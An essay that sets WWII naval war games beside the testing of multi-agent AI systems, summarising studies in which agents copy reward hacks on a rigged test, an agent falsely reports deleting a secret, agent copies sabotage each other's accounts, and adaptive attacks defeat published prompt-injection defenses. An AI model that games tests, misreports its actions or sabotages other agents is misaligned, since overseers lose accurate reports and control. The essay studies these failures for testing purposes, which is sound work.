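Fifteen of the 17 Allied ships at Savo had radar. In theory, the sets on the destroyers Blue and Ralph Talbot could detect a cruiser about 19,300 yards away. Samuel Cox puts the range at four to ten miles and notes that the two ships were 14 miles apart and moving away from each other, which left a gap. But Blue came within 5,000 yards (about two and a half nautical miles) of the Japanese line, well inside either range.

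Blue's radar was working, since it had detected bombers at 27,000 yards the previous morning. Ships are harder to find than aircraft because islands, reefs and friendly vessels also return echoes. An operator had to watch a signal rise and fall on a screen and judge what had caused it. Blue's operators were exhausted and had little practice at this. In good conditions, 45 minutes' warning would have been possible, and a well-trained crew needed only three to six minutes to reach battle stations.

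Some commanders did not want to use radar. At Savo, Bode had Chicago's search radar switched off in case it gave away the ship's position. Scott did the same on his flagship in October, after a Navy dispatch suggested that the Japanese could detect the signals. *Adaptation in Ambiguity* (Haley, 2026) finds no conclusive evidence that they could. Haley also points out that the Navy had no operational radar before 1940, so neither the war games nor most of the exercises could have taught officers when to use it.

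### What went wrong besides the scenario

The prewar exercises had left out small battles in narrow waters. Even if they had included such battles, unfamiliar ships and too much information would still have caused trouble.

Hone argues that leaving small-group tactics to each commander worked in wartime only when the ships had practiced together. It worked for a destroyer division off Balikpapan, in Borneo, early in 1942, and for Scott at Cape Esperance. By November, losses and the pace of the campaign forced commanders to lead whatever ships were available. One report from the time said "we are paying heavily for" throwing forces together just before a battle.

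Mikawa's ships had not trained together as one force either, though four of his five heavy cruisers belonged to the same division, and following the flagship in single file required little coordination. Every captain had also learned the same night doctrine, which was to hold fire, launch torpedoes, then shoot. Young notes that Scott had to explain in writing, and then by signal light on the way to battle, things that Japanese crews did by reflex. A common doctrine seems to have partly replaced practice as a team, but Mikawa's line still broke into separate groups halfway through the battle, and they risked hitting each other.

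The information problem was different, because adding radar sets and radios could make it worse. Hone writes that captains off Guadalcanal had enough data to understand the battle but could not process it. Each captain had to combine radar reports, radio messages and what he could see, and remember where a dozen ships had been a few minutes earlier, while commanding his own ship. Many gave up and fought whatever was in front of them. At Cape Esperance, Scott doubted correct radar reports because he knew some of his own destroyers were in the same direction as the reported contacts.

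Comparing the five battles roughly separates these causes. Scott had drilled his ships but had an unclear picture of the battle, and he won a confused victory. Lee had barely organized his force but understood his radar, and he won after losing the use of his destroyers. Callaghan had neither advantage, and his force lost cohesion. The comparison is only suggestive because there were so few battles and the opponents were so different.

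### Did the Navy learn quickly?

Hone defends the system that produced these defeats. Because the Navy let each admiral choose his own tactics, Scott, Callaghan, Lee and Thomas Kinkaid, Wright's predecessor, devised different ones within a few months. The results were inconsistent, but the fleet could compare several methods instead of waiting for headquarters to revise one. Hone thinks Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the whole Navy, pressed for an early offensive partly because he expected his officers to learn faster than the Japanese.

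Given Scott's drills and new formation, Powers goes too far in objecting that the surface admirals made little effort to change how they fought. A better objection is that the lessons did not spread reliably. Young writes that the Navy had no established way to distribute them, and that Cape Esperance persuaded many admirals that Savo had been a fluke. *Cape Esperance* argues that later commanders copied Scott's single line too rigidly, with heavy losses.

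Freedom to experiment probably helped the Navy find better methods, but part of the remedy was to limit that freedom. In June 1943, the Pacific Fleet issued a common manual, PAC-10, so that ships could join a new group at short notice and already know how it would fight.

### Unfamiliar partners and risky tests in AI

By analogy, AI agents that pass their tests as a team may fail when they have to work with unfamiliar agents. Suppose a hospital spends months testing an ordering agent with its own stockroom agent, and both use "confirmed" to mean that someone has approved the order. The hospital then switches to a supplier whose agent uses "confirmed" to mean only that a message has arrived. The ordering agent treats this reply as an approval and stops looking for other suppliers, so the hospital runs short. Scott and Helena had a similar misunderstanding over "Roger". Testers could look for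 such problems by replacing some agents with unfamiliar ones from other developers. Mikawa's success suggests that a shared standard for messages would help too, although agents might still interpret it differently.

The naval record also suggests that testers tend to leave out the riskiest conditions. American officers kept their night drills simple partly to prevent collisions, so crews first experienced real confusion in battle. A company has similar reasons not to let untested agents delete patient records or move large sums of money. But it can often let them do so in a copy of the database or with play money, where a mistake does little harm. The Navy had no similarly safe way to practice high-speed turns in the dark. These substitutes are less useful when the danger depends on how people react, for example if several banks' agents freeze accounts on the same morning and worried customers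 rush to withdraw their savings.

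## Experiments with groups of AI agents, and the arithmetic of scale

Unfamiliar partners are one reason a group of AI agents might fail after each member has passed its own tests. Another is that agents read one another's work, which can change what they do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) compared agents working alone with agents that could see their teammates' work. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing the design, sample size and predictions in writing before starting.

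### A test that honest agents could not pass

Every agent received a programming problem and a file of tests for checking its code. One faulty test expected an answer that no correct program would give. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could fail the faulty test or report it, while a cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer that the test expected. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent exploits a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

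Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's code from the previous round. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

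The 94 percent figure applies to gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in the first 14 experiments. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat, compared with none, raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

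In the first round, 33 percent of the team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence. Team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. This part of the difference between one agent and a team came from the wording, so a developer could have found it by giving a single agent the team's instructions.

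Much of the copying would also have shown up in a test of one agent. In several experiments, Vaid used no live teammates and gave an agent a record that contained a cheat from an earlier experiment. Testers may be able to learn how an agent behaves in a group by testing it alone, as long as they can show it what it would see in the group. But a planted record, like the Navy's paper ships, contains only what the testers thought to include.

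### What rejecting a cheat changed

Vaid also showed agents the same cheating code while varying the accompanying record. Agents copied the code most often when it was labeled "accepted." Rejection reduced copying, but less than one might expect. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) that saw a cheat there went on to cheat.

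There are two plausible explanations. Agents may treat the label as permission, since they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The code also shows them how to pass, since every correct program failed and the cheat worked. The second explanation would account for the copying of rejected cheats. If it is right, deleting rejected cheats from the record instead of just labeling them might help, but nobody has shown that this works.

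The effect could carry over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32 percent for agents whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39 percent versus 32 percent).

### Networks of 256 agents

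To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. In every network, one planted agent cheated in each round and 64 others always submitted correct code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On one of the two problems, the share of cheaters in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

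Copying cannot explain all of this. Eleven percent of each network's 191 live agents is about 21, but the planted cheater had only six neighbors, so most of the early cheaters must have started without seeing its code. Their teammates' failures may have prompted them. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none in small teams with an empty record.

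The task also mattered a great deal. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network also had a planted cheater. A test with only that problem would have suggested that cheating does not spread.

The study has other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in real use. Every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest program could pass. The total of 20,111 counts each agent once per round. The 9,167 agents in the network experiment, for example, were 2,292 agents over four rounds.

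Anthropic's models are not immune either. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used different cheats and found a different order among the models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheats in up to 85 percent of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1 percent of its first attempts. But when GPT-5.5's code failed and it received the error report, it cheated in as many as 29 percent of cases in some set-ups. A test that ended after the first attempt would have missed this.

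### Two trials with real tools

Agents in these experiments had one narrow task. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents much more freedom. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. They could run commands, install software and edit their own instructions. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests or tried to make them fail.

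Many of the failures involved one agent and one person. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the provider's server.

The researchers also tried four ways of trapping agents in a loop. In the last, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a question. The agents kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (word fragments), which is not much text for that length of time. But nobody had set an end point, and Flux had also created a permanent background task to check for new messages.

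Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen. People started most of the agents' actions, and the task-scheduling software often broke down, so these agents may have been less independent than later ones will be.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial with a built-in conflict. Three copies of the same Claude model shared a computer, and each was instructed to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, the agents had no information about each other. Over four hours, they disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

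Each order was harmless, and an agent alone on the computer would have had no other agent to fight. Anthropic ran the trial 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle.

### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

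Copying is one cause of shared mistakes, as Vaid's experiments show. But agents can make the same mistake without seeing each other's work, because copies of one model with similar instructions tend to make similar choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a shared software project, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, whereas people would have chosen more varied names.

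The same habit can exhaust a shared resource. In another trial, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Refusals can lead to more refusals, because a refused agent asks again and makes the system busier. Confusion can also build. During one of the attempts to start a loop, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. Each post gave it more text to misread. The exchange lasted about six minutes.

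Ash had correctly described Flux's mistake but did nothing to stop it, and Ash's task did not require it to. Responsibility among the people behind the agents can be just as unclear. In the programming conflict, nobody had said which of the three orders took priority.

Agents from different companies make this harder. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three kinds of deployment: one organization controls every agent, several organizations deploy agents under shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. When agents interact across organizations, failures can arise between them that no single organization's controls can reach. A bank, for instance, can test its own agent thoroughly and still have no right to inspect, retrain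 or switch off another company's agent that it deals with.

### Testing a whole system, and how the test can mislead

An obvious response is to test the agents together. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see how far such testing can go. The researchers divide the case for fielding a system into a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. They consider the argument the weak part for AI agents. Testers can complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the agents to behave the same way in the field.

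One reason is that the system in use may no longer be the one that was tested. An agent that keeps a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates it. It may choose new tools or information sources, and more agents may join after the system has passed its tests. Two agents can also give answers that are each valid but conflict when combined. If the whole system then fails, testers may struggle to tell which part caused the failure.

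A test can also start from unrealistically clean conditions. When Vaid gave teams of 256 agents an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. After a few weeks of real work, the record would no longer be empty and might contain an accepted cheat, so this result alone does not show that large teams are safe.

Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims. A company might show, for example, that two particular agents can handle refunds under $100 with access to one database, instead of trying to show that its agents are safe in general. Testers would judge the whole sequence of actions as well as the final answer, measure how much results vary between runs, and have software enforce certain rules while the agents work. Some evidence would come only after deployment, which would start small. Each piece of evidence would expire under set conditions, and somebody would be responsible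 for the remaining uncertainty.

These proposals are sensible, but some of the methods they depend on are not mature. A narrow claim also helps only if the company keeps to it, and the company may be tempted to raise the refund limit or connect a second database without repeating the tests.

### What 10,000 clean runs leave open

Even a realistic test has trouble with rare failures. Suppose that testers run an agent 10,000 times and see none. Assume that every run has the same chance of failure, *f*, that the runs are independent, that the testers notice every failure, and that real use resembles the test. The chance of a clean result is then (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

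(1 − *f*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3 / 10,000

If the true failure rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 runs would finish without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.) A rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce about 300 failures in a million similar uses. The real number could be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish these possibilities. To lower the upper bound to one failure in a million uses, testers would need about three million clean runs.

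All 84 of Claude Opus 5.5's cases were clean. By the same calculation, that leaves open a cheating rate of up to about 3.5 percent in that set-up, if the cases were independent. But Vaid's usual design was 14 problems with six attempts at each. If all six attempts at a problem always came out the same way, the test would contain only 14 independent results, and the upper bound would be about 19 percent. Repeating a problem shows how much the model's behavior on it varies by chance, but reveals less about how the model would behave on untested problems.

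Independence also matters after release. A company might be able to fix 300 failures one at a time if they are spread over a year. At the same average rate, all 300 could happen on one morning if copies of the same model all fail when a supplier changes the format of its invoices.

### How the number of pairs grows

A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500, which is 11,100 times as many. If testers tested each pair for an hour, working nonstop on one pair at a time, they would finish the small group in under two days and the large one in about 57 years. Ten agents also form 120 groups of three, and 1,000 agents form more than 166 million.

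This count assumes that any agent can meet any other and that every pair is different. In practice, many agents will never interact, and many will be copies of one another. If 1,000 agents use only five combinations of model, instructions and tools, there are 15 kinds of pairs, including those in which both agents use the same combination, and testers could try them all.

The shortcut works less well as agents accumulate different memories. Two copies that have spent six months with different customers may no longer respond the same way. The shortcut also requires testers to know which kinds of agents will meet, which is difficult outside a single company.

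### When cheating dies out and when it grows

Whether cheating spreads depends on how many agents see it and how readily they copy it. If *k* other agents see each cheater's work, and each copies the cheating with probability *p*, then one cheater produces *k* × *p* new cheaters on average. If that number is below 1, each generation of cheaters tends to be smaller than the last, and the cheating dies out. If it is above 1, the number of cheaters tends to grow.

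Here is how that works with an invented value of *p* = 0.1, starting from one cheater:

| Agents that see each cheat (*k*) | New cheaters per cheater (*k* × *p*) | Average number of new cheaters in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 32 |

In a trial with seven agents, at most six can see the first cheat. If each of the six copies it with probability *p* = 0.1, there is a 53 percent chance that none does, so more than half of such trials would show no spread. If a company then deployed the same agents where 20 others read each piece of code, cheating could grow quickly, even though no agent had become more likely to copy.

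*k* can stay the same as a network grows. If each of 10,000 agents sees six neighbors, *k* is still six. The danger comes from shared files, message boards and memories that many agents read. Even with *k* = 20 and *p* = 0.1, cheating dies out by chance about 18 percent of the time, because the first few cheaters may have no imitators. One large trial in which cheating doesn't spread is therefore weak evidence that it won't, and testers should repeat the trial.

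The calculation assumes that agents copy independently, that *p* is constant and the same for all of them, that each cheat reaches agents that have not yet seen one, and that nobody removes cheats or warns others about them. Growth must eventually slow, because any real network runs out of new agents to reach.

Vaid's percentages are not estimates of *p*. The 94 percent figure covers agents that saw at least one accepted cheat, and some of them would have cheated without an example. The 44 percent figure covers agents with at least one cheating neighbor, whose cheating they could have seen over several rounds. In later rounds, the neighbor might have copied the agent. Multiplying 0.44 by six neighbors gives about 2.6 new cheaters per cheater in each round, but the share of cheaters took three rounds to grow by roughly that factor.

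Hu and colleagues derive a more careful version of the formula. In their model, each agent sees *k* earlier pieces of code that passed the automatic check. While cheats are still rare, their share of the passing code changes by this factor from one step to the next:

*R* = *kθ* / *u*

Here *θ* is the chance that an agent copies a cheat when exactly one of its *k* examples contains one, and *u* is the chance that it solves the problem when none does. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so cheating spreads more slowly when *u* is high. If *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1 (again invented values), cheating declines on easy problems, where agents succeed 80 percent of the time and *R* is about 0.6. It grows on hard problems, where they succeed 30 percent of the time and *R* is about 1.7.

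This fits what the researchers saw when agents passed code along a chain. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it increased. An easy test could therefore mislead even with the right number of agents. The formula is also limited because it assumes that agents choose their examples at random and never cheat unless they have seen a cheat. In Vaid's first team experiment, a third of the agents cheated without having seen a cheat.

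### Groups that correct errors, and small tests that work

Groups can also limit a problem that one agent has started. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when the record contained one unlabeled cheat. When one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them.

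But the warnings were much less effective after an automatic check had accepted the cheat. At that point, 82 percent of agents still cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label. The location of a warning also mattered, since a note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record made almost no difference.

Hu and colleagues found that a separate AI reviewer reduced the number of cheats in the delivered code, although even the best reviewers rejected some honest solutions. When another agent combined several agents' attempts into a final program, cheats almost never survived if at least one agent without the cheating habit had passed the check, which gave the combining agent a good answer for comparison.

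Groups may also find things that separate agents miss. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, share a forum and review each other's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison is uneven because the group used about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the code that both searched, the group and the separate agents found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so using both methods was worthwhile.

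However, agents do not automatically combine what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time. A single agent given all of the group's facts was right nearly every time.

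Some group effects appear in very small groups, so people who cannot run a trial with thousands of agents can still study them. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which pairs of agents tried to choose the same one of two words. Agents gained points for a match, lost points for a mismatch, and could remember their last few rounds. The researchers looked at which word the whole group settled on.

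For one pair of words, two agents using Meta's Llama model were enough to make the outcome certain. For another pair, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. With a Qwen model and a third pair, the result kept shifting as the group grew, until it had about 10,000 members. The researchers simulated the largest groups from each model's recorded probabilities because running that many live agents would have cost too much. They warn that current tests may miss risks that appear only at certain group sizes.

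Other evidence is more reassuring about extrapolating from small groups to large ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examines how agents respond to the majority opinion in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. For all three models tested, the response followed the same general curve at every size. The majority's influence stayed about the same or became slightly stronger in larger groups, so a test with a small group would have revealed the effect but might have understated it.

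Developers could therefore run the same test with 2, 20 and 200 agents and see whether the results change. If the results barely change, a larger group is less likely to behave unexpectedly. This is no guarantee, since the outcome of Qwen's word game was still changing well beyond 200 agents.

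## Who plays the enemy: opposing fleets and red teams

A test with an opponent is only as demanding as the people who play the opponent. Navies had their own officers play the enemy, and these officers knew their own fleet far better than the enemy's. Some invented attacks that nobody had prepared for. But officers could also leave out the enemy's most dangerous weapon because they did not know it existed. AI developers have a similar problem when they ask a red team to attack a model before release.

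### Americans playing the Japanese

According to The Tides of History, the enemy in a Fleet Problem was usually Japan but occasionally Britain or an unnamed country. The "Japanese" ships were American, with American guns, torpedoes and safety rules. After seven destroyers ran aground at high speed one night in September 1923, the Navy cut back realistic night training, so the officers playing Japan could not attack in the dark as Japanese crews would. Assuming that an enemy thinks or fights as you do is called mirror-imaging.

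The Americans got Japan's strategy largely right. Orange's night torpedo attacks in the Newport games were close to what the Japanese navy planned. Steeljaw Scribe writes that the navy intended to use a special Night Battle Force, whose ships later did most of the night fighting in the Solomons.

The exercises lacked the weapon this force would use. The Type 93 torpedo burned its fuel with compressed oxygen instead of air. According to Cox, it could run 22 nautical miles at 35 knots, or 12 at 50 knots, and Japanese ships typically fired it from 6 to 11 miles away, while American ships typically fired theirs from within 5. At 50 knots, a torpedo covers 10 nautical miles in 12 minutes, so it could hit a ship on a steady course whose captain thought he was out of range. It also left very little wake, and some crews thought a submarine had hit them.

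In 1940, an informant described the Type 93 torpedo to the US naval attaché in Tokyo. Naval intelligence passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, which dismissed it because it did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo than its own and thought compressed oxygen was too dangerous. The danger was real. Both the American and British navies had experimented with oxygen torpedoes and given up, and the Japanese had several accidental explosions before they succeeded in 1935. But the bureau assumed that Japan had the same limits it did. Similarly, after an American assistant attaché sat in the cockpit of a Zero, Japan's new fighter, in January 1941, some of those who read his report accused him of overestimating its speed.

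By Cox's count, Type 93 torpedoes sank nine American destroyers and seven cruisers, three of them at Savo Island, and killed more than 3,100 American sailors. The American fleet did not learn the torpedo's true range until it recovered intact examples in 1943.

The exercises deserve only part of the blame. The Navy had held nearly all its Fleet Problems before the informant came forward, and an umpire could not apply a range that no American knew. But the umpires could have tried several ranges. If Newport had played the same battle with Japanese torpedoes that reached 5 miles and then 15, officers would have seen how much their formations depended on torpedo range. This would not have required any secret information, though it is easy to suggest in hindsight.

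### Sabotage at the Panama Canal

Officers playing the enemy could also be inventive. In Fleet Problem III, in January 1924, Blue's fleet had to get from the Pacific to the Caribbean through the Panama Canal while Black attacked the Caribbean end. Time reported that the exercise started two days late because two aircraft returning from an errand in Costa Rica found Black's secret anchorage by chance. One of the pilots dropped ripe tomatoes on the carrier Langley and hit it three times. The organizers then gave Black time to hide somewhere else.

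Black's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Hamilton Bryan, entered the Canal Zone dressed as a civilian and left candles representing dynamite at important points such as the control room of the Gatun locks. He then posed as a newspaper correspondent, chatted with Blue officers at their headquarters and read the papers on their desks. The umpires discounted his work because the authorities would have restricted civilians much more tightly in a real war.

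Ensign T. H. Hederman, one of Bryan's junior officers, went further. StrategyPage's *Ensign Hederman Blocks up the Panama Canal* includes his own report. He sailed ashore in a 15-foot sloop, put on an enlisted man's uniform and went to the Miraflores locks. He let the battleship California pass because former classmates on deck might have recognized him, then climbed a rope onto the next battleship, New York. In the morning he changed into his officer's uniform and said he was inspecting the fleet's gunpowder. A gunner opened a magazine for him as the ship approached the Culebra Cut, a narrow part of the canal.

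According to StrategyPage, the umpires ruled that Hederman had sunk the New York and blocked the canal. Time does not mention Hederman and reports that the exercise ended in a battle at the Caribbean entrance, where the umpires declared Blue's battleships disabled. The canal fared badly in both accounts, and *Panama Canal*, a newspaper report from that month on Papers Past, says the umpires called for $30 million of new defenses.

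The objection to Bryan's raid applies less to Hederman's, because the crew he fooled were taking part in the exercise. But Hederman had genuine uniforms and knew how an American battleship worked, and a foreign saboteur would have had to acquire both. An insider is therefore good at finding weak procedures, such as opening a magazine for an unfamiliar officer, but can make them look easier to exploit than they would be for an outsider.

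### Dönitz's mock convoy

Germany's submarine force tested group attacks against a weak opponent. Its commander, Karl Dönitz, expected Britain to gather its merchant ships into convoys, as it had in the First World War. A convoy is hardly easier to find than a single ship, and one submarine can sink only a few of the ships in it. Dönitz wanted to spread submarines in a line across the convoy's likely route. The first to sight the convoy would call the others by radio, and they would attack as a group, or "wolf pack." He tried group attacks in the German armed forces' Baltic maneuvers of 1937 and later in the Atlantic.

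The most detailed account of the largest trial is an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare. In May 1939, 15 submarines formed five packs of three along a line several hundred miles long. The "convoy" was four German ships, two of which took turns as targets and escorts. One pack soon found it and radioed the others. Over the next 48 hours the submarines attacked repeatedly in very bad weather, and 13 of the 15 arrived for the final attack.

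The article calls the trial wholly artificial and weighted in the submarines' favor. The trial had nearly four submarines for every ship, whereas the Atlantic convoys of that autumn had 30 to 40 merchant ships each. Submarines also misreported their positions and lost contact with one another. Dönitz still concluded that "the convoy would have been destroyed."

Rear Admiral Werner Fürbringer, the naval command's senior submarine planner, disagreed. He expected every British convoy to have escorts that could find and destroy submerged submarines, and he thought a campaign against British trade was pointless until submarines could evade sonar. Dönitz wrote an angry rebuttal. Events in 1940 supported Dönitz, as German submarines got around sonar by attacking on the surface at night, but by 1943 the escorts had become about as dangerous as Fürbringer had feared.

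Dönitz also estimated that he needed 300 submarines. Sagerholm, in *The Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, traces this figure to an open-ocean exercise in the winter of 1938–39. But according to Weapons and Warfare, the navy prohibited submarine exercises in the Atlantic until the spring of 1939. The winter event was most likely a war game, as Dönitz describes it in his memoirs. Germany had 57 submarines when the war began, of which only 26 could operate far out in the Atlantic.

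### How the Allies adapted

The first real pack, in October 1939, failed. Dönitz had planned to use ten submarines but could send only six, which had never trained together. A mine sank one and destroyers sank two more. The commander at sea found it impossible to coordinate the others and recommended that headquarters on land direct them. Dönitz at first credited the pack with sinking nine ships from one convoy, but it had sunk four.

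Packs did much better from the autumn of 1940. HistoryNet describes four submarines sinking 11 of the 42 ships in one convoy that September. In his postwar essay *The Conduct of the War at Sea*, Dönitz (1946) claims that the first convoy battles proved the tactics correct. Those battles did confirm one result of the May trial, that submarines could gather around a convoy by radio.

Finding the convoys was harder than the trial had suggested. As British defenses improved near the coast, the submarines had to move into the open Atlantic, where convoys could steer around them. In July and August 1941 the submarines found very few convoys. Dönitz blamed the size of the ocean and his lack of aircraft. He did not know that the British were reading his radio orders and routing convoys away from his submarines.

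The packs also depended on frequent radio messages, and the Allies could locate a submarine by taking bearings on its signals from several places. Sagerholm writes that Dönitz refused to believe these bearings were accurate enough to matter. Accounts of the May trial mention no attempt by the mock convoy to locate submarines this way.

Dönitz also claims in his essay that in 1941 the attack succeeded every time his submarines made contact with a convoy. HistoryNet's account of a convoy from Gibraltar that December contradicts this. The convoy had a small aircraft carrier and 17 escorts under an excellent commander. The Germans sank the carrier, a destroyer and two merchant ships, but lost four submarines and gave up. With better radar, aircraft and escorts, the Allies sank 42 submarines in May 1943, and Dönitz temporarily withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic. He acknowledges in his essay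 that Germany had not recognized before the war how far behind it was in radar.

HistoryNet blames the lack of serious German war gaming. It argues that a good game would have shown that early success would lead Britain to strengthen its escorts, pushing the submarines into the open ocean, where packs were harder to assemble. The reasoning is sound, but a game would have helped only if someone had thought to ask how Britain would respond. The Americans gamed for two decades at Newport without playing a large submarine campaign against trade. Dönitz's winter game, if it took place as he remembered, did let the convoys choose their own routes. But a game that covers one campaign cannot easily represent an opponent who spends three years inventing new equipment.

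### An attack the Germans never used

The British tried harder to think like the other side. From January 1942, a unit in Liverpool played both submarines and escorts in war games, worked out countermeasures and trained escort crews to use them. Other British analysts looked for better tactics that the Germans might adopt.

They found one, according to *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025). The submarines in a wolf pack gathered as a group, but each captain then attacked on his own, with no local commander and no expectation that he would communicate with the others. The best captains slipped between the escorts and fired at single ships from close range. The British worried that the submarines might instead stay outside the escorts and all fire at the middle of the convoy at once.

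The two methods have opposite effects on large convoys. Suppose one convoy has four times as many ships and escorts as another and covers four times the area. Its perimeter is only twice as long, so its escorts are half as far apart and a submarine is half as likely to get through. But the convoy is also twice as deep, so a torpedo fired into it from outside is about twice as likely to hit something. If the Germans had adopted the method of firing from outside, the large convoys that protected ships so well would have become a liability.

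Lloyd and colleagues tested the idea with a computer simulation of Convoy SC 107, which German submarines attacked in November 1942:

| | Submarines present | Torpedoes fired | Ships sunk | Ships sunk per submarine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks, over four days | 14 | 32 | 15 | 1.07 |
| Simulated group attack, within minutes | 16 | 64 | 29 | 1.81 |

Each torpedo was about as effective in the simulation as in the real attack, but the simulated attack did better because the submarines fired more of them. Every simulated submarine fired four torpedoes, whereas three of the 14 real submarines fired none and the other 11 averaged about three. In a simulation of a much smaller convoy of tankers, the group attack did about as well as the real one.

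The simulation's defenders do not adapt, a weakness it shares with Dönitz's trial. It assumes the escorts notice nothing until torpedoes start hitting ships, which is reasonable for a first attack in 1942, when many escorts lacked working radar. After a few such attacks, the British might have switched to smaller convoys. The researchers discuss this response but do not simulate it.

The Germans never adopted the tactic. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that nobody in Germany analyzed convoy battles in this way, that Dönitz liked to direct operations himself, and that Nazi culture celebrated the lone hero. The British analysts were right about the weakness in their own convoys but overestimated how flexible the Germans would be.

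### Fixed and adaptive attacks on AI models

Developers usually begin red-teaming with their own staff. They also hire outside specialists, give early access to government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and hold public contests with prizes. Human red-teamers read each response and decide what to try next, as the 20 researchers did in Shapira and colleagues' two-week trial. In automated red-teaming, one model typically writes the attacks and another judges whether they worked, so testers can make far more attempts.

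Some automated tests only run through a fixed list of known attacks. This is a good way to compare two models, but a real attacker can abandon whatever fails and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their developers' own tests. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people also got past every defense they faced.

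The researchers used considerable computing power and expertise in these attacks, so the figures apply to determined attackers, not typical users. But a publicly available defense has to withstand determined attackers too.

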